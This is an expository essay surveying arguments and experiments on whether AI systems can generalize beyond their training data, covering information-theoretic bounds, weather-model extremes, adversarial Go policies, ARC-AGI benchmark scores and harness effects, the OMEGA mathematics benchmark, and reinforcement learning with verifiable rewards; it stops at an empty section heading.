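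Roli and colleagues could reply that everything inside a computer is defined in advance, so there is nothing truly new to find there. But then the limit comes from the agent's environment, and the same agent would not face it when controlling a robot arm in a workshop. They reject this too, because they think a robot without preprogrammed rules for the task can only succeed by luck. Researchers could test that claim by giving a trained robot unfamiliar objects and a task with several steps that nobody had described, then comparing its time with that of a robot moving at random. If the trained robot were much faster across many such tasks, it would be strong evidence against their claim.

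Roli and colleagues exempt the human brain from the limits they ascribe to machines only because they conclude that organisms do things no computer program could do. They base this on the improvisation of people, crows and chimpanzees, whose possible actions can't be listed in advance. But the fact that nobody can list these actions doesn't imply that no program could produce them, and they don't identify any process in the brain that a computer couldn't simulate. They draw a comparison with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They accept that people can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it missed, although the work never ends. Developers extend a model in this way when they retrain an AI system on its failures, and a system that keeps being extended isn't confined to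 the possibilities it began with.

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also claims that an AI agent's actions can't arise from the history of its internal organization, because its inputs determine its outputs. A commenter in an online discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that a language model's weights and the text in its context are such a history. This objection succeeds against the claim as stated, but it doesn't address the paper's fuller account of agency, in which an organism's history matters because the organism rebuilds itself from it.

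Roli and colleagues also concede that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency by observation, and that their argument might then have no practical importance. They defend it as a better explanation of living things. They may well be right, but a difference that can't be observed doesn't help anyone predict what a machine will do.

### Complex systems and computability

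Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith take a different approach in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which argues that the brain is too complex for mathematics to capture. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning and criticizes it. In outline:

1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
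2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
4. Therefore, human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, thinks the first premise is wrong about the goal of AI research. He distinguishes emulating a system (reproducing its internal steps) from simulating it (getting the same outputs by any method). AlphaZero plays excellent chess without copying a grandmaster's brain. Human intelligence also varies from person to person, so a machine would only have to fall within the human range rather than match any particular brain.

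Landgrebe and Smith say that an approximate model of a complex system fails because its errors grow exponentially. This gives good reason to doubt that software could predict what one person will say next week, but little reason to doubt that it could hold a sensible conversation. A weather simulation soon diverges from the actual weather, but it can keep producing realistic weather for as long as it runs.

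The third premise also claims more than the evidence for it supports. Showing that something is mathematically impossible requires a proof, such as Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that currently known methods can't model complex systems fully, and then appeal to physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no better mathematics will come. Rapaport adds that a textbook on complex systems that they cite describes such systems as algorithmic.

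People have to act in a complex world with partial knowledge too, so acting in it can't require a perfect model. Rapaport argues that leaving things out is even necessary, because a mind that tried to take account of everything would never act.

Landgrebe and Smith made one claim that observation could test, that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. In July 2023, Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably already did this, although he didn't think it understood what it was saying. Chatbots still make mistakes in conversation, but the claim that collecting enough data was hopeless has not held up.

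They also say that complex systems don't produce a stable distribution from which to draw adequate training examples, so the future may differ from anything in the training data. This is a reason to expect failures on unfamiliar cases, but experiments are needed to find out how bad those failures are. People also do worse when the world changes.

Peter Denning and Ted Lewis reached a similar conclusion by ranking machines by what they can learn. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) presents their hierarchy, in which each level can learn functions that lower levels cannot:

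| Level | Kind of machine | Their example or description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation | A thermostat |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 2 | Supervised learning | A network trained on labelled photographs |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | AlphaGo and AlphaZero |
| 4 | Many interacting agents | Programs that share a common workspace |
| 5 | Creative AI | A machine that is creative without a human team |
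| 6 | "Aspirational" AI | A machine that reasons, understands and is conscious |

They wrote that no machine had reached level 5 or 6, that creativity is a deeply social process, and that general intelligence depends on communities and language in ways nobody yet understands. From this they drew the "tantalizing" conclusion that human intelligence is not computable.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "no machine has done it" to "no program could do it". A list of what machines had failed to do by 2019 can't establish that something is not computable in the exact sense that the halting problem illustrates. Denning and Lewis also name no function that a level 5 machine could learn but a level 4 machine couldn't, so the hierarchy gives no definite test for creativity. Their social argument is stronger, but it also applies to people. A person who grew up without language or company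 would probably not do original science. If intelligence needs a community, it makes sense to test a machine that works within one, and agents can already exchange messages with people and one another.

### The information bound

Information theory provides the most exact argument of this kind. The algorithmic information in an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros contain little algorithmic information, because a short program can print them. A typical sequence of a million coin tosses contains about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the sequence can reproduce it.

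Consider a program that is closed, meaning that it receives no input once it starts, and deterministic, meaning that it uses no randomness. Anyone who has the program and knows the number n can run it for n steps and read off its state. So

K(state after n steps) ≤ length of the program + log₂ n + a small overhead

The term log₂ n is the number of bits needed to write down n, and the overhead covers the instructions to run the program and a few bits to mark where the number ends. A one-megabyte program (8 million bits) therefore gains only about 40 bits in a trillion steps, since log₂ of a trillion is about 39.9. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, so applying a procedure f to x adds at most the information in f and a constant.

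An argument against machine novelty needs two more premises:

1. A closed, deterministic program gains almost no algorithmic information as it runs.
2. An AI system is a closed, deterministic program.
3. Producing something new means gaining algorithmic information.
4. Therefore, an AI system produces almost nothing new.

The first premise, that computation without new input adds little algorithmic information, is a theorem. The second, that AI systems run without new input, is false of most systems in use, because chatbots receive messages and agents receive the results of their actions. A single 64-bit reading from an instrument can add more algorithmic information than a trillion steps of computation without input.

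A program can also exceed the bound by using randomness. If it records a million coin tosses, it gains about a million bits of algorithmic information but learns nothing. (Most software uses pseudorandom numbers, which a deterministic formula computes from a short starting value, so it usually doesn't get even this gain.) If a stream of coin tosses scores so highly, algorithmic information is a poor measure of what people mean by a new idea.

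Algorithmic information also undervalues mathematical proofs. If a theorem has a formal proof, a program can find one by trying every possible text, shortest first, until a checker accepts one. The program needs to contain only the theorem, the checker and a few lines of code, so the proof it finds contains almost no algorithmic information beyond these, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. By this measure, centuries of work by mathematicians would count for almost nothing. Turing's complaint about people who see no value in working out consequences applies here too.

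The bound would also cover human brains if the universe were closed and followed deterministic laws that a computer could simulate. Everything people have written would then add very little information to a description of those laws, the starting conditions, and the time and place to look. Anyone who thinks people would still produce new things in such a universe has to reject the third premise.

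### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues trace the difficulty to the assumption of an observer with unlimited computing time. For such an observer, the rules of chess and a fully trained AlphaZero are nearly the same thing, because the training procedure is short to describe and the time needed to run it doesn't matter. For anyone else, they are very different, because AlphaZero's weights take up megabytes and took thousands of hours on specialized chips to obtain.

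They therefore propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Let X be some data and T a limit on computing time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, find the one that makes this total as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

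A secure pseudorandom generator shows how computation can increase information in this sense. Suppose it stretches a secret 256-bit number into a million bits. The output contains little more than 256 bits of information for an observer with unlimited time, but it looks like nearly a million random bits to one who can't break the generator in the time available. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. They also show that such output has almost no epiplexity, because the time-limited observer can't learn any structure from it.

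To look for structure, they experimented with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, starting from random patterns, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | What happened in training | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
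|---|---|---|---|
| **15** | The model soon predicted the result almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| **30** | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| **54** | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

All three programs are tiny and took the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced data that a limited learner could learn a lot from. Running a short program can therefore create learnable structure, but it doesn't always.

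The same reasoning applies to the common claim that a model trained to imitate its data can learn nothing beyond the process that produced them. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules for a grid of cells produce recognizable objects that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with enough computing power would run the rules. An observer with less does better by learning the kinds of object and how they behave, although none of them appears in the rules. A learner with limited computing power can therefore end up with a longer and richer program than the one that generated its data.

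The mathematical results about structure are more modest than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. They say this is very little structure compared with what natural data appear to contain. Their measurements are estimates, because nobody can search all possible programs. The simpler of their two methods adds up how much a network's error during training exceeds its final error. It usually gives values several times higher than the more rigorous method, though the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

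Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that a simulator of market stress can teach a risk model how crises develop, but that the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse once the model receives the simulator's code. Hughes and colleagues' definition likewise depends on the choice of observer. A machine's output may contain nothing new for someone who has its code and unlimited time, but still contain much that is new to everyone else.

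High epiplexity in one dataset doesn't show that a system will keep producing new structure. Rule 54 on 64 cells has a finite number of patterns, and a good enough learner would eventually master them. But Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version, which measures how much structure remains in the data for an observer who already has a particular model. Researchers could apply it to a closed system such as a self-play program by training a model on the first month of games, then measuring how much structure it could still learn from each later month's games. If the amount fell towards zero, the system would have stopped producing structure that was new to that observer. If it stayed high, the system would still be producing new structure that the observer could learn, even though the system's algorithmic information had grown by only a few dozen bits.

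## Controlled tests on cases unlike the training data

Experimenters can measure how badly an AI system fails on unfamiliar cases by leaving a known kind of case out of its training and then testing the system on it. Weather forecasting suits this test because decades of records show what a model was and wasn't trained on.

### A weather model that never saw a strong hurricane

An AI weather model such as FourCastNet learns from past weather, whereas a conventional forecasting program solves equations for how air moves and exchanges heat. FourCastNet takes 20 variables describing the atmosphere at one moment, predicts their values six hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step.

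Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet could learn from weak tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) to forecast the strongest ones. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers sorted the 1979–2015 training data by the lowest pressure in the tropics. They made five training sets from these data and trained five copies of the model on each, with each copy starting from different random weights.

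| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of unseen Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| **Full** | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| **Random removal** | A quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About as good as with the full set |
| **No strong storms** | All data with tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, roughly Categories 3 to 5 (also a quarter) | Far too weak |
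| **No strong Western Pacific storms** | The same, in that ocean basin only | In that basin, much better than with no strong storms at all |
| **No strong North Atlantic storms** | The same, in that ocean basin only | In that basin, much better than with no strong storms at all |

The main test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One of them, Hurricane Lee, gained 85 miles an hour of wind speed within a day. Models trained on the full or randomly reduced data forecast this about a day late, but almost all their forecasts reached Category 5 strength. Models trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, and none of their forecasts went beyond about Category 3. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models weakened it towards the intensities in that data. The smaller training set was not the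 cause, since models trained on randomly reduced data still forecast Category 5 strength.

Ordinary checks would have missed the problem, because the models trained without strong storms did as well as the others at forecasting global weather, weak storms and even the paths of strong storms. Nothing in their output indicated that their forecasts of strength were wrong, so a forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming.

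Results were more encouraging across ocean basins. Models trained without strong storms from the Western Pacific, but with strong storms from elsewhere, forecast that every Western Pacific test storm would intensify. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly contain information about location, so a model could have learned that strong storms occur only in certain places.

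Even without strong tropical storms, the training set contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. FourCastNet did not transfer what it learned from these to strong tropical storms, which draw their energy from a different process and have different wind patterns. It could therefore apply what it had learned about one kind of storm to a new place, but not extend what it had learned about weak storms to much stronger ones.

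The successful forecasts also did not depend on the model having learned the physics. In a real tropical cyclone, above the layer of air near the surface, the force from the pressure difference balances the forces from rotation. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong storms.

### Other weather models and other extremes

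Sun and colleagues tested one kind of event on one model, chosen partly because it took little computing power to train. They expected other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in the same way. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, without retraining any models, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that calendar month, going back to 1979. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each grid cell and time separately. They compared AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the leading European physics-based model.

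Most of the AI models forecast average weather more accurately than the physics-based model, but the physics-based model was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The physics-based model had no such cap, probably because an equation for air pressure holds even at pressures nobody has measured.

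Part of this cap may come from how those AI models were trained. They issued a single forecast and learned to minimise its average error, which favours less extreme values. Newer models produce many possible forecasts. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared some of them with the European centre's set of physics-based forecasts in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. One AI model, FGN, gave a better forecast of the storm's position for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, but it still underestimated peak winds.

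This result is consistent with the hurricane experiment. A storm's path depends largely on common large-scale winds, and the newer models had strong storms in their training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on global weather and a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. Learned models can therefore forecast storm strength well. But only an experiment that withholds strong storms from training, as Sun and colleagues' did, can show whether a newer model extrapolates or has learned better from the storms it was given.

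GraphCast predicted Dubai's 2024 rainfall well even though the event had no local precedent, according to Zhang and colleagues. The title *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* refers to the likely reason, which is that similar events had happened elsewhere. An event that is new to one region may still resemble cases in the training data of a model trained on the whole planet.

### Opponents trained to beat superhuman Go programs

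Self-play can leave gaps in a Go program's training data without anyone removing cases from it. Some positions may never come up because neither side has a reason to play towards them.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for such gaps in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training opponents specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same opponents beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use the method without a computer's help.

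Wang and colleagues attacked versions of KataGo that had been trained on games against such opponents as a defence, and found that the core weakness persisted. This result applies to the programs of the time, and current ones may be more robust. It still shows that a program can be far better than any person in the games it normally plays and lose reliably in others with the same board and rules.

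A human professional who lost in this way would probably look for the cause and change tactics within a few games. KataGo's weights stay constant while it plays, so it can't learn from its losses and can make the same mistake in every game until its developers retrain it.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined general intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and proposed measuring that instead of skill at particular tasks (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Developers can raise a system's skill at almost any fixed task by giving it more data and training, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of how well the system will do on an unfamiliar one. A system is more efficient if it needs less experience to do well. If one person plays competent chess after 50 games and another needs 5,000,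 they end up with the same skill, but the first acquired it more efficiently.

Measuring efficiency requires tasks that nobody has prepared the system for. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to supply such tasks, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since produced two more versions. All three are meant to require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide.

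| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the test-taker gets** | A few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change | The same | A game on a 64 × 64 grid, without instructions |
| **What it has to work out** | The rule behind the change | Rules that need several steps or depend on symbols | What the controls do, how the game works and how to win |
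| **Typical time for a person** | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes | About 7 minutes per game |

The winner of a 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1 solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, the best entry reached 53.5%, helped by extra training during the test. Models that write out their reasoning before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, then made rapid progress. Language models that answer without this step still did poorly in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

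ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used tasks chosen to be harder to solve by brute force (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). But a developer can still have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. With enough such puzzles, the private tasks are no longer far from the training distribution, even if no one has leaked them.

The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that training contributed to the model's score.

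### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces static puzzles with interactive ones. The official prompt says only that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with an action. Depending on the game, the model can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games use no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and each combines several mechanics that build on one another over successive levels.

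Ten members of the public tried each game, and the benchmark includes only games that at least two of them finished. Automated checks rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries. Of the 135 games chosen, 25 are public. The 110 private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less than it did with earlier versions of the benchmark.

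The score for a level depends on how many actions the system takes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the number a fairly efficient person needed on first seeing the level. A cap limits the reward for beating the human number, and later levels count for more. A system that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 scores 1% on that level. An overall score of 25% can come from finishing every level with twice the human number of actions or from solving only a few levels efficiently.

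Nor does 100% represent an average person. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The formula counts only experience within the game. It excludes how long a system thinks between moves and everything it learned in training. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the game, but that experience is so different from a system's training that equal scores don't imply equal efficiency over a whole history of learning.

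### Seven months of scores and a dispute about memory

The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, ARC Prize reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, the OpenAI model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

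The Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface. Under it, a model keeps the notes it chose to write in its visible replies from one move to the next, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the private reasoning. When the record grows too long, this harness condenses earlier material, a process called compaction, so the model can continue.

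OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what went wrong when the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. After each move, the official harness discarded the reasoning behind it, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as much text.

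Astra's results show how much depends on this memory. Developers can set how much a model reasons before it acts, and ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |

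With the Standard harness, more reasoning mostly helped, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct so much at every move. With the Provider Adapter, it made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW itself had published, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

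The headline is exaggerated. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only preserves the model's earlier conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in OpenAI's July test and scored only 38.3%, on easier games than the private ones Astra faced. Most of the difference between its score and Astra's must come from the model.

ARC Prize originally had good reason to rule out special harnesses, because people can build their own understanding of particular games into the software, which doesn't help with other games. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. Retained reasoning and compaction are different because they are general features, which OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products.

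The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant for judging whether an AI system can adapt to a game unlike its training data, because a person would remember their own thoughts while playing, and so does a deployed agent. Astra went from solving part of the benchmark to solving nearly all of it when it had a fuller record of its own reasoning, with no change to its weights. Testing a model with little memory can therefore badly underestimate the system that people will use. However, ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how the model reached its solutions.

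### What Astra did in the games

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to remain less efficient than people, solving games only after much more exploration. Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

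Astra's notes show that it invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which actions to take in what order. In a separate test with a harness that let it write and run code, it built tools as it went. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the rules of combat and one for the guards' movements. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

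These results count against one practical version of Jaeger's argument that algorithms can't pick out what is relevant until a person has defined the problem. Nobody told Astra which objects mattered or what counted as winning, and it worked this out by experimenting. But the problem was better defined than most that Jaeger has in mind. Astra had the information that it was playing a game and could win, and the designers had made sure that a solution existed.

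ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't describe the model's training data, so Astra may have practised on many invented games in the same style. Such practice is less likely to explain the whole score than it was for the earlier benchmarks, because the private games have different mechanics. Even with such practice, Astra would have had to work out each private game's rules, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it would handle a wholly unfamiliar kind of task.

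ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its reason is that the test, unlike a research project or a business, has a tightly bounded format, "closed-ended" mechanics and goals, and actions that always have the same effect in the same situation.

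### Three kinds of generalization in mathematics

ARC-AGI scores don't distinguish between applying a familiar method to a harder case and finding a new method. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, a different team from the one that ran the hurricane experiment, built a mathematics benchmark that tests these separately. They based its three parts loosely on Boden's kinds of creativity:

- **Exploratory:** the model trains on easy problems of one type and then faces harder ones. It might count rectangles inside an octagon in training and inside a 12-sided figure in the test.
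- **Compositional:** the model learns two skills separately and then has to combine them. After finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **Transformational:** the test problems look like the training problems, but the familiar method fails or becomes hopelessly long.

One transformational problem is to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. In training, the model learns to list the possible whole-number and fractional roots and try each one. Here, the only candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. The solution is to substitute x = t − 2/t, after which most terms cancel and leave

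t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4

Multiplying by t⁵ gives a quadratic equation in t⁵, with the solutions 8 and −4. Both give the same real root, x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196.

Computer programs generated all the problems from 40 templates, so the researchers knew exactly what the extra training contained. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 1,000 problems at a time, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

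Exploratory generalization improved most. On one kind of logic puzzle, where the model started at 30% accuracy, training raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at the levels it practised and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The benefit faded as problems got harder still. For greatest common factors, accuracy on the hardest level stayed at 3%, even when training included every level below it.

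Compositional generalization improved little. The model often mastered both skills but gained only a few points, or nothing, on problems that required combining them. When the researchers replaced one or both skills in the most successful pairs with related skills, the gains shrank or disappeared.

On transformational problems, accuracy often remained at 0%. It rose by 10 points on one group of problems, but the model's written reasoning showed that it was still using the familiar method and succeeding only where that method happened to work. On another group, about matrix rank, the untrained model solved 70% and the trained one about 40%. Practising one method had apparently made the model less likely to try another.

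Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on the benchmark without further training. Accuracy was near 100% on the easiest levels and fell towards zero on the hardest. Arithmetic mistakes explain only part of this drop. On matrix problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, the share of its reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% at the easiest level to under 40% at the hardest, while the share spent on guesses rose. These models are now well over a year old, and the course of the ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that such failures are weak evidence about later models.

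### Old methods that are new only to the model

OMEGA's test of "transformational" reasoning is narrower than the term suggests. Kekulé's ring was new to chemistry, but the substitution that solves the fifth-degree equation is an old technique that a model may have read about before the experiment began. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) makes the same point about OMEGA's problems in general, which come from familiar areas such as algebra and geometry. The experiment controlled the extra training but not the original training on text. A success could therefore mean that the model recalled a method, and a failure could mean that the extra training had suppressed one it already knew, as seems to have happened with the matrices.

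Later work supports this caution. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tested models with about 7 billion weights on 100 transformational problems. The base model solved 42 of them before any of the training under study. No version of the model solved another 34, most of which involved intersecting graphs or equations like the one above. Only the remaining 24 or so could show a difference between training methods. An average over all 100 therefore mixes problems that need no new idea from the model with problems that are too hard for it.

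*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) used OMEGA to compare two sets of worked solutions for training OLMo3-7B, another small model. The model trained on varied solutions later solved 45.4% of the unfamiliar problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 39.4% for the one trained on similar solutions. This suggests that seeing several methods in training helps. But the reinforcement learning that followed included other problems from the same unfamiliar groups, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could solve them after training only on familiar problems. Both follow-ups used small models, so they don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do. Whether this kind of training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable is a separate question that requires experiments with many attempts per problem.

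### People set the tasks

In all these experiments, people chose the task and decided what counted as success. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues asked for the strength of a storm, and the OMEGA team generated problems whose answers a computer could check. An AI system that succeeds has adapted to a case someone else picked. That ability is what matters for many jobs, but it isn't open-endedness.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing goal-setting, since the player has to discover the goal. But a designer put that goal into the game, and the game ends when the player reaches it. Astra's strategies may have been new to people watching, but a fixed set of games allows only a limited number of them.

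Inventing the games was the most open-ended work on the benchmark. The foundation set up its own game studio for this and found that thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

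Researchers could instead ask an AI system to design the games. They would apply the same test to each new game, have people play the games, and see how long the sequence stayed open-ended for those players. ARC Prize says it is considering how future benchmarks could evaluate "open-ended innovation".

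## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The small model in the OMEGA experiments improved through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers used the same kind of training, on a much larger scale, to produce reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. RLVR may only make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, in which case the base model (the model before RLVR) limits what the trained model can achieve. But if RLVR adds methods that the base model lacked, repeated rounds could take a model far beyond the text it first learned from. To test this, researchers give both models the same problems many times and compare which ones each can solve.

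### How RLVR works

For a single problem, one step of training goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of separate attempts, for example eight.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs a program against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It ignores the reasoning.
3. The training software converts each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better the attempt did than the group's average.
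4. The software adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, this gives:

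| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 0 |
| **1** | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| **4** | +1 | −1 |
| **7** | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| **8** | 0 | – |

A single success among seven failures gets a large boost. But if every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (The software adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the problem, even if one attempt was nearly right and the others were nonsense. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens mostly on problems just beyond a model's abilities, which are the ones it would have to learn from to extend those abilities.

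If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, eight attempts will all fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives this probability as 43% for a problem the model solves one time in ten, and 92.3% for one it solves one time in a hundred.

### Counting the problems a model can solve

The usual measure of what a model can do in many attempts is pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of success on a given problem, then

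pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set, and training raises that chance to 60% on four fifths of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 48% |
| **8** | 8% | 80% |
| **64** | 47% | 80% |
| **160** | 80% | 80% |
| **256** | 92% | 80% |

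The model trained with reinforcement learning is better for getting one good answer, but the base model will solve more problems if the user can make 256 attempts at each and reliably recognise a correct one. The training has made the model far more useful for most purposes while reducing the range of problems it can solve.

Researchers estimate pass@k by generating a larger number of attempts, n, and counting the correct ones, c:

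pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n generated are all wrong. If only 2 of 256 attempts are right, pass@128 is still about 75%.

A model can fail every attempt at a problem it is able to solve. After 256 failed attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. Counts of "newly solvable" problems can therefore include some that the base model missed by chance.

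### The base model catches up

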